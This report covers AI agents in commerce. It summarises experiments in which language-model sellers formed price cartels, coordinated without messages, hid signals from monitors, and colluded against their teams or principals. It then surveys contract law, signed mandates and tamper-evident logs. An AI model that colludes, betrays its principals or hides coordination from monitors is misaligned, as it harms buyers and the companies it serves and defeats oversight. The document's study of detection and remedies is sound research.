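Explicit collusion is easier to recognise because the agents write it down. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction with eight rounds of sealed bids between three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Each agent had to maximise its own profit. Messaging the other agents was optional, and the instructions did not say what the messages were for.

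All 13 models, most of them from 2025, formed cartels in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum prices, took turns winning and urged each other not to undercut. A seller running on Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". OpenAI's o3 model scored each game's transcript from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

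These percentages call for some caution because the judge, o3, was also one of the models under test, and it scored what agents wrote, not what buyers lost. The instructions also told each agent that it was solely an execution algorithm and that others handled risk checks, which may have discouraged it from considering whether price-fixing was legal. No version of the instructions prohibited collusion. Even so, the quoted messages are hard to read as anything but price-fixing.

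Blocking messages between sellers did not end the coordination. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller told a buyer that it would ask for 40 if the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. Because this was a sealed auction, the deal let the pair secure a match at the expense of competitors who were following the rules, although agreeing on a price is normally just bargaining.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment with more recent models. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One argued in the opening round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel,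 the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence, because competing sellers with identical costs should also end up charging the same. How far the price was above 10 matters more, and Anthropic does not give that figure. The agreed minimum prices are much stronger evidence of collusion.

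In another experiment from the same study, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their software project the same name, which suggests why copies of a model might easily find a common price. But similarity does not always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the glove example, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time, reducing everyone's reward.

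Agents can also hide signals in messages that look innocent, so a clean transcript does not rule out an agreement.

### Deals that harm the principals

The two agents in a negotiation may also have a common interest that their principals do not share. If the manufacturer will accept no less than 60 euros a case and the hospital group will pay no more than 50, the agents should part without a deal. But if both companies' software suppliers reward their agents for closing deals, the agents may settle on 55 euros. Both agents are then rewarded for a deal that loses each company 5 euros a case.

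A price-based index would miss this, because 55 euros looks like a fair compromise. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by the loss to the objective the agents were supposed to serve. The loss is the value of the result the agents would normally reach minus the value of the result with a colluding coalition. In the glove example, making no deal is worth 0 euros to the two companies together and the deal at 55 euros is worth −10,000 euros, so the loss is 10,000 euros.

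The agents worked in teams on tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. All members were supposed to maximise the team's total score. The researchers gave two agents a secret channel and checked whether the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team. They also used a language model to check the messages for signs of collusion.

When the pair had no instruction to collude, its advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude, but 11 of 19 is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect, random variation would produce a rise in about half of the models. The channel also let the pair communicate more, so any benefit might come from better coordination rather than secrecy. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose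 in 15 of the 19 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. When agents were not told to collude, the collusion score for their messages rose by at least one point on a five-point scale in only two models. In other cases, agents planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A company that reads only the messages could therefore miss a harmful deal or raise an alarm over a harmless one.

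An agent's position also affected how much damage it could do. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources reliably achieved their aims, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed. A purchasing agent that controls a whole hospital group's orders deserves closer monitoring for the same reason.

These agents were teammates, usually running on the same model, not negotiators for opposing companies. Researchers can use the experiment's method to measure deals that harm principals, but its results do not show how often a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would make such deals.

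### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Critics can fairly object that the simulated markets are too simple. Most have few sellers, identical costs, steady demand and visible prices, all of which make collusion easier, and none has new competitors entering. Some instructions may also push agents towards collusion, such as the simulated auction's description of the agent as an execution algorithm.

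The objection about instructions applies less to Fish and colleagues. The second version of their instructions came close to encouraging the GPT-4 agents to undercut, and prices still stayed above the competitive level. Prices were also high when demand varied at random and when one seller had a better product. But the tests with more sellers and unequal information support the critics, because prices there sometimes came close to the competitive level.

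Evidence from real markets comes mostly from older pricing software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which have to report their prices to a public database. According to Lee's summary, profit margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a station that adopts the software alone.

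The petrol study does not rule out other explanations. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, and stations chose whether to adopt it. Fast software can also raise prices without learning to collude. If a station knows that its competitor will match any cut within minutes, it will expect to gain few customers by cutting its price. Lee cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that prices can rise for all sellers when some reprice faster than others.

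The petrol market is evidence against the claim that high prices appear only in simulations. But it is a poor guide to the glove market, because drivers pay the price on the sign, while a hospital group can negotiate privately and ask for a discount on a large order.

### What competition law prohibits

The US and EU bans on price-fixing apply to the agreement between companies, not to the high price itself. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which companies stop short of a full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. In both systems, a company may normally watch its competitors' prices and respond to them on its own.

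In 1962 the law scholar Donald Turner gave the classic reason why the law does not prohibit tacit collusion. A court can order companies to stop meeting or exchanging messages, but it cannot sensibly order them to ignore each other's prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that the law should cover tacit collusion too, because buyers pay the same high price either way. Software strengthens Posner's case by making tacit collusion easier. It also weakens Turner's practical objection, because a court could order a company to remove a competitor's price from its software's inputs, even though it could not tell a sales manager to forget that price.

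If manufacturers' agents agree by message to charge 48 euros, the case looks like an ordinary cartel. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm as under the control of the company that uses it, so the company remains liable. The company's liability is less clear if its agent merely receives such a proposal. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had sent travel agencies a message about limiting discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had distanced themselves from it. Courts have yet to settle whether a manufacturer "knows" about a message that only its agent has processed.

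*Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, by Ghaemi, argues that requiring proof of intent and agreement leaves a gap in the law when agents learn to charge high prices by themselves. If two manufacturers' agents reached a price of 48 euros just by watching each other, an authority would probably struggle to prove an infringement under current law.

Shared pricing software lies between these cases. Competitors may never speak to each other, yet all send private data to one supplier whose program recommends prices to each of them. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which supplies such software to landlords, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement. The terms bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and require any private data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment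 on unequal information as support for this approach, because prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's price history.

Competitors can use the same software without breaking the law. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a US appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. The customers who sued were no longer claiming that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the court found that the licences themselves did not restrain competition. Two glove manufacturers that buy agents from the same developer would probably be in a similar position, provided the developer did not pass information between them.

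Some American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has expressly prohibited the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has made it easier for such lawsuits to survive an early motion to dismiss. The law covers other commercial terms as well as prices, so it could apply to delivery or payment terms. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents.

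Regulators have also warned companies not to blame their software. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance". Keppo and colleagues cite an earlier warning from a senior official at the department about cartels that operate without any human involvement. Such speeches indicate what the department may investigate, but it must still prove an agreement.

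Competition law does not help much when two agents harm their own principals. Those losses raise questions of contract and of the software supplier's liability.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but it is unreliable. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such an instruction, prices fell from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written ban and found no reliable improvement. Their sellers chose quantities of several products and colluded by dividing the products between them, so an agent might not have recognised that the ban covered its behaviour. A company that profits from high prices also has little reason to add the instruction.

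Penalties worked better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published rules and sanctions, used software to look for signs of collusion in the market results, and applied the sanctions automatically. The system logged each step in a record that nobody could alter. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of 90 runs to 5.6 per cent. Garra reduced agents' profits when prices stayed high, in proportion to the overcharge and the chance of detection. The agents did not know the formula, yet their prices fell almost to the competitive level.

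| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the instructions (Garra) | Index based on price | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Ban in the instructions (Keppo and colleagues) | Price compared with competition | +57% | −29% |
| Automatic, logged sanctions (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |
| Penalty that grows with the overcharge (Garra) | Index based on price | 0.57 | 0.08 |
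| Extra seller with random prices (Garra) | Index based on price | 0.57 | −0.37 |
| One agent cannot see its rival's past prices (Keppo and colleagues) | Price compared with competition | +22% | +7% |

Garra's figures come from only seven runs per condition, and the index for the extra seller uses a different competitive benchmark. The penalties also depend on knowing the competitive price. Researchers can calculate it from their own formulas, but a regulator would have to estimate it from costs that manufacturers prefer to keep private.

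Checking an agent's reasoning for misleading explanations is not enough to detect collusion, because an agent can collude and still describe its behaviour accurately. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the reasons nine models gave for their prices with the patterns in those prices. With three sellers, GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its behaviour best, yet it still charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model openly reported its cooperative intentions but described the causes of its price changes less accurately.

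Monitoring is more useful when it covers both messages and results. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each reduced collusion. But between competing companies, a shared record of prices could help sellers notice and punish discounts. An independent auditor should hold such records, and the manufacturers should see only their own entries.

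The hospital group can also protect itself without detecting collusion, by inviting more manufacturers, keeping the losing bids secret and setting a maximum price before the auction. In the opening example, a maximum of 40 euros would have limited the cartel's gain to 4 euros a case instead of 13. If the maximum is too low, though, the group may turn away every honest manufacturer and end up without gloves.

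## When a deal binds and who answers for it

The hospital group's agent can accept 42 euros a case, and the manufacturer's agent can confirm the order, before anyone at either company has read the exchange. In most legal systems, whether the group now owes 42,000 euros depends on whether one side made a definite offer and the other accepted it on the same terms.

Sales law settles several points that A2A leaves open. Many sales between companies in different countries fall under a 1980 United Nations convention, the CISG. Under the CISG, a counteroffer ends the original offer, so once the group's agent had replied to 46 euros with 40, it could no longer hold the manufacturer to 46. The manufacturer may withdraw an offer until the group's agent sends an acceptance, unless the manufacturer has promised to keep the offer open. A reply that changes the price, quantity, payment or delivery date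 is a counteroffer, so if the group's agent accepts 42 euros but writes "payment after 90 days" instead of 30, the companies have no contract yet.

### Software as its user's tool

Software is not a legal person. It cannot own money or appear as a defendant, so courts attribute its acts to a person or company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim decided in 2024, the chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that bereavement discounts could be claimed after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

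Legislatures could make some AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies. The Law Commission of England and Wales discussed the idea in July 2025 without recommending it. An agent that was a legal person would need its own assets or insurance, because otherwise a company could win a case against it and collect nothing.

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without an individual's review, which is broad enough to include a language model. The drafters foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

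Section 14 removes only the objection that no human took part. Other law still determines whether the agents' messages amount to an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms mean. Both parties must also have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from their conduct.

The United Nations took up the same idea in a 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts, which drew partly on the American act (Lambert, *The U.N. Convention on Electronic Contracting*). By May 2025 the convention had 19 parties, and more than 30 states had put its provisions into domestic law (Castellani, 2025, *Closing the Trade Digitalisation Gap*).

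### The UN Model Law of 2024

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality.

Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed its formation or intervened in it. This resembles section 14 of the American act. Article 6 extends the protection to contracts written in computer code and to terms that change with outside data, so the glove price could follow a published index of rubber prices.

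Article 7 governs attribution, which means linking an action to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for this, for example by accepting a trading platform's rules. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out. If the hospital group rents its agent from a software company, a court would consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the deal. The group set the price limit and receives the gloves, so the purchase is almost certainly the group's. The group cannot escape attribution just because the agent did something unexpected.

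Article 8 gives the user a limited way out. The other side may not rely on an agent's action if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the group's agent offers 420 euros a case instead of 42. The group had no reason to expect this, and any glove manufacturer should recognise the mistake, so the manufacturer could not enforce the price. But if the agent offers 51 euros, one above the group's secret limit, the group has to pay, because the manufacturer has no way of knowing that the group did not expect the offer.

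Article 8 covers programming errors, third-party interference and unpredictable output from a system that works as designed. But it may protect users less as the weaknesses of language models become better known. A company that has read about agents exceeding their limits or following planted instructions will find it harder to argue that it could not have expected such behaviour.

States can also leave out Article 8, because UNCITRAL made it optional. Some who prepared the text thought existing law was sufficient and feared that a special rule would interfere with it.

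No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's September overview of adoptions has no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2026). In May, the Parliament of Mauritius passed a similar rule in *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*. A contract between two automated systems will be valid there even if nobody reviewed the individual steps or the result. The act adds no rule on attribution or unexpected actions, and the government had yet to set a start date.

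A template for Commonwealth countries may help spread the UN's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the European Union is considering options ranging from putting the UN text into EU legislation to publishing model contract terms.

Until more states act, the answer can depend on where the two companies are. In the PhosAgro purchase, the buyer was Russian and the seller Indian. UNCITRAL's overview lists Russia as a party to both the CISG and the 2005 convention, and India as a party to neither. A court would therefore first have to decide which country's law applied. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 attributes a message to the company whose system was programmed to send it automatically, so the contract could still be binding without a shared treaty.

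### Do the legal frameworks exist?

Anthropic's Project Deal took place in San Francisco, where two Claude agents could form a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California adopted in 1999. In its April 2026 account of the project, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", but this is wrong on the basic question of whether such deals can bind.

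The statement is more accurate about the details, as the following table shows.

| Question | What existing law provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Can two agents form a contract unsupervised? | Yes, in nearly all American states and in countries with similar rules | The position in countries without an express rule |
| Whose contract is it? | Normally the user's | Who counts as the user when several companies build and run one agent |
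| Can the user blame the software? | Generally not | When an unexpected offer is excusable |
| What if one side made a mistake? | Ordinary rules on mistake | Whose knowledge counts when a model handled the talks |
| Can the user recover a loss from the supplier? | It depends mainly on their contract | What standard of care a negotiating agent should meet |

Lawyers are now working on some of these gaps. The UN text contains rules for legislatures but no clauses that two companies could paste into a contract. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project, running until March 2027, to write standard clauses for companies and consumers. In *Work programme of the Commission* (2026), UNCITRAL's secretariat asked for permission to join the project. The Commission agreed in July, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026),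 a report by observers from ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre.

The European Commission has started similar work. In April it called for experts to advise on model terms and guidance covering validity, risks and liability (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission*). These projects build on existing law, which leaves some practical questions unanswered.

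The agents in Project Deal closed deals without their users' approval. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think real-world agents should do this. Under section 14, the lack of approval does not by itself prevent a contract from forming.

### Whose mistake, and whose knowledge?

Courts normally hold people to what they appear to have agreed. In Singapore and England, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew about the mistake. The leading case on how this rule applies to software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

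Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off its supply of market prices and left few orders for traders to accept. B2C2's program then used its backup price and sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. The buyers were customers whose loan-funded positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

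Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the majority considered what the programmer knew and intended from the writing of the program until the trades. They asked whether the programmer had foreseen that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and had intended to profit from that mistake. The judges found that the programmer had set the backup price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short. They also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine lost by four votes to one.

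In dissent, Jonathan Mance argued that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades.

The majority's test suited B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, so the same inputs always led to the same price. Its programmer had also chosen the unusual price. A language model may compose an offer that no person chose. The model's developer never considered gloves, an engineer connected the model to a catalogue, and a sales manager wrote the mandate.

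In the earlier example, the manufacturer's agent accepts the offer of 420 euros within a second, under a mandate to take any price above 30. The sales manager never imagined such an offer, so a court that applied the majority's test strictly would find no knowledge of the mistake and would probably hold the group to the price. Under Mance's approach or Article 8, the group would almost certainly escape. The majority's test could also reward companies for asking few questions about how their agents might profit from errors.

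The test still works if the mandate states the intention. If a sales manager writes "if the buyer seems to have misplaced a decimal point, accept at once", that instruction shows the kind of knowledge that Quoine could not prove.

Another approach is to treat what the agent processed as known to its principal. Courts already treat employers as knowing many facts that their employees learn at work. Doing the same for agents would stop a company from escaping responsibility by keeping its staff out of the conversation. But it is hard to say what should count as known to a language model. A fact may be in the text the model received without having influenced its answer, and its written reasoning may not describe how it reached that answer.

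When UNCITRAL prepared the Model Law, it considered a rule on the user's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer that state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. This would have extended the reasoning in *Quoine* beyond the programmer. UNCITRAL dropped the rule and left judges to identify the relevant facts.

### The order for 1,000 cases

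The glove order is harder than the offer of 420 euros because neither agent sent anything unexpected. Both wrote "1,000 cases at 40 euros", but the group meant cases of ten boxes and the manufacturer meant cases of eight. Article 8 does not fit this order well, since the group expected its agent to send exactly those words. The *Quoine* test does not help either if the manufacturer's staff did not know that the group counted differently.

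Courts have long dealt with such misunderstandings. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, two companies agreed on a cargo of cotton from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, one sailing in October and one in December, and each side said it had meant a different one. The buyer did not have to take the December cargo. American law now follows a more detailed version of this principle, set out in an influential summary called the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*.

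| What each side had reason to know | Likely result for the glove order |
|---|---|
| Neither knew of the other's meaning | No contract |
| The group's agent had mentioned "10,000 boxes in total" | Ten boxes a case |
| The manufacturer's agent had sent a catalogue page showing eight boxes | Eight boxes a case |
| Each had received the other's figure | No contract |

Judges may avoid the first result by deciding that one meaning was more reasonable, for example because most glove suppliers pack ten boxes to a case. The CISG also gives weight to what a reasonable company in the same position would have understood. If there is no contract, the group can return the gloves but cannot demand replacements at 40 euros, which is a poor outcome for a hospital that has run out.

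The middle rows of the table show why an agent's knowledge matters. Suppose the catalogue page was one of 300 that the group's agent processed, and no employee opened it. Under the 2005 convention, a message normally reaches a company once the company can retrieve it at its chosen address, whether or not anyone reads it. A court could reasonably add that a company that uses software to read its mail should answer for what the software overlooks, but no leading case has yet settled the point for language models.

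### When an agent exceeds its mandate

Lawyers distinguish an agent's actual authority, which the principal has given it, from its apparent authority. The hospital group may have secretly told a human buyer to pay no more than 50 euros. If the group has presented the buyer as its purchasing manager, the manufacturer can reasonably assume that the buyer may agree to 58. The group is then bound, although it can take action against the buyer.

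These rules do not apply directly to software, which cannot legally be an agent. The user is instead bound because the software's offer counts as the user's own. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that courts should apply agency law to artificial agents anyway. A company would then be bound only by what it had authorised or had led others to believe it had authorised. The drawback is that software has no money to compensate the other side if it exceeds its authority, as a human agent may have to do.

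In practice, both approaches usually lead to the same result. The manufacturer cannot see the group's limit of 50 euros, so a deal at 58 binds the group and leaves it 8,000 euros worse off than if it had walked away. If the group had told the manufacturer that its agent could not spend more than 50,000 euros, the manufacturer could not claim to have believed the agent could spend more, but it would also have learned the group's reservation price.

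The group can publish a limit higher than its real one, such as 60,000 euros an order. Its agent could still overpay by up to 10,000 euros, but the manufacturer could not enforce an order for 420,000. The group should not set the published figure by a fixed formula, or the manufacturer could work out the real limit from it.

An agent may also need permission from the company it deals with. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop through customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon at an early stage of the case, distinguishing the customers' permission from Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. The dispute is about access to computers, not the validity of purchases. A manufacturer could similarly refuse an agent access to its ordering system, even if the hospital group has authorised that agent.

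### Who bears the loss

The group normally bears the 8,000 euro loss, because the Model Law puts the risk of an automated system's output on its user. It can shift the loss to the manufacturer if the manufacturer knew of the error or caused it by deception. If the manufacturer planted a hidden instruction in a catalogue, the group might be able to cancel the contract for fraud, whether or not Article 8 applied.

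A claim against the software supplier depends mainly on the group's contract with it, which the Model Law does not affect. Suppose the group pays the supplier 3,000 euros a year and the contract limits compensation to one year's fees. Even if the supplier admits that a defect caused the 8,000-euro overpayment, the group recovers at most 3,000 euros and bears the other 5,000. The group could negotiate a higher limit for deals that exceed a maximum price it has set in the software, since the supplier can test for that failure and insure against it, but a supplier is less likely to accept responsibility for every disappointing price.

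Product liability law offers little help. Under new EU rules that apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, but the rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so they do not cover a hospital group that paid too much for gloves. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

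Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new claim, and defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the loss or that somebody else shares the blame.

Courts may treat a software supplier as its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued a company whose software screens applications for employers. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the claim could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed an age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of a large group of applicants. The 2024 ruling rests on discrimination statutes that cover employers' agents, so it is weak support for a claim in a contract dispute, such as one over the price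 of gloves. But it shows that a supplier cannot always rely on the defence that it only sells tools.

### Signed mandates

Companies can avoid some disputes by recording what each agent may do. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. It works alongside A2A and adds signed records called mandates. An AP2 mandate is narrower than an agent's full mandate because it contains only what the user chooses to sign and show.

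In the version Google announced, a user who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance, which describes the desired purchase and can include conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The seller signs a list of the goods and their price. A user who is present approves that list by signing a cart mandate. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

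For the gloves, the purchasing manager could sign an intent mandate for "1,000 cases of sterile EN 455 gloves, at most 60,000 euros, before 18 December". Changing 60,000 to 90,000 would then make the signature check fail, as would changing a signed A2A Agent Card. If the group later denies having authorised the purchase, the manufacturer can show that somebody with the group's key approved that text.

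However, the signature does not prove that the manager used the key, or that the group had allowed the manager to spend so much. It also preserves the word "cases" without defining it, so both companies could sign the order and still disagree about 2,000 boxes. AP2 is also designed for payments, but the manufacturer may send an invoice that the group pays 90 days later, by which time the companies may already be arguing about what they agreed.

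### Identity, caps and approval

An identity check connects an agent to a company. Sber's platform uses bank identification for this, and Visa introduced a protocol in October 2025 that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents by their digital signatures. Such checks protect the manufacturer from an impostor who orders gloves in the hospital group's name. The "business wallets" that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would help companies prove who they are and who may represent them.

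A spending cap enforced by separate software prevents an unauthorised payment, which is more useful than proving afterwards that the payment was unauthorised. In a dispute with its supplier, the group can also show that it set a cap of 50,000 euros and that the software allowed a payment of 58,000. The cap is of little use in a dispute with a manufacturer that never knew about it.

The group can require human approval for large orders, but it should tell the manufacturer that no deal above, say, 45,000 euros is binding until the purchasing manager signs. Otherwise its agent's acceptance may create a contract before the manager has signed. UNCITRAL notes that parties can make human involvement a condition of their agreement, and Article 5 does not override such a condition. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, also recommends setting points at which a person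 must approve an agent's actions.

Approval can weaken the group's position later. A manager who approved 58 euros a case can hardly argue that the price was unexpected. The record shows when somebody used the manager's account to approve the order, but not whether the manager read it carefully. Anthropic's trial with analysts suggests that reviewers often follow their agent, so a click on "approve" is weak evidence of independent judgement.

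### What a log can show

In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes a hash, the kind of short code that Agora uses to identify documents. The software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the function that computes the code. If the manufacturer changes entry 5 from 42 euros to 46, that entry's hash changes and the later hashes no longer match. The manufacturer could hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to the hospital group or an independent service. If it then rewrites earlier entries, its chain will no longer match the hash that the other party holds.

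Such a log shows that nobody changed the entries after that point, but they may have been false or incomplete to begin with. The manufacturer could, for example, have left out an embarrassing message. An omission is easier to expose if both agents sign every message and each company keeps the other's signed copies.

| Record or control | What it helps to prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
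| Signed mandate | The key's holder approved this exact text | Both sides understood the text the same way |
| Identity check | The agent belongs to this company | The company authorised this order |
| Spending cap | The user set a limit | The counterparty knew of the limit |
| Human approval | Somebody used this account to approve the deal | The person examined the deal |
| Tamper-evident log | The recorded messages have not changed | The log is complete, or the model's stated reasons are the real ones |

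In the dispute over cases, the log could matter more than any signature. It might contain the catalogue page showing eight boxes, or a note from the manufacturer's agent that the group seemed to expect ten. The note would support the group's claim that the manufacturer had reason to know this, even if the agent's account of its own reasoning was unreliable.

Experts could also restore the agent to its recorded state and run it a hundred times to see how often it detects the difference. This would show how the model tends to behave but not what happened in the original talks, and it would work only if the supplier had kept the same version of the model.

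UNCITRAL mentions operation logs as an example of information that other laws may require companies to disclose, but the Model Law contains no duty to keep or disclose them. Companies therefore need to agree in advance what they will record and how long they will keep it. The hospital group also has to decide who may see its log, because it may contain the 50-euro limit and the manufacturer will bid again next year.
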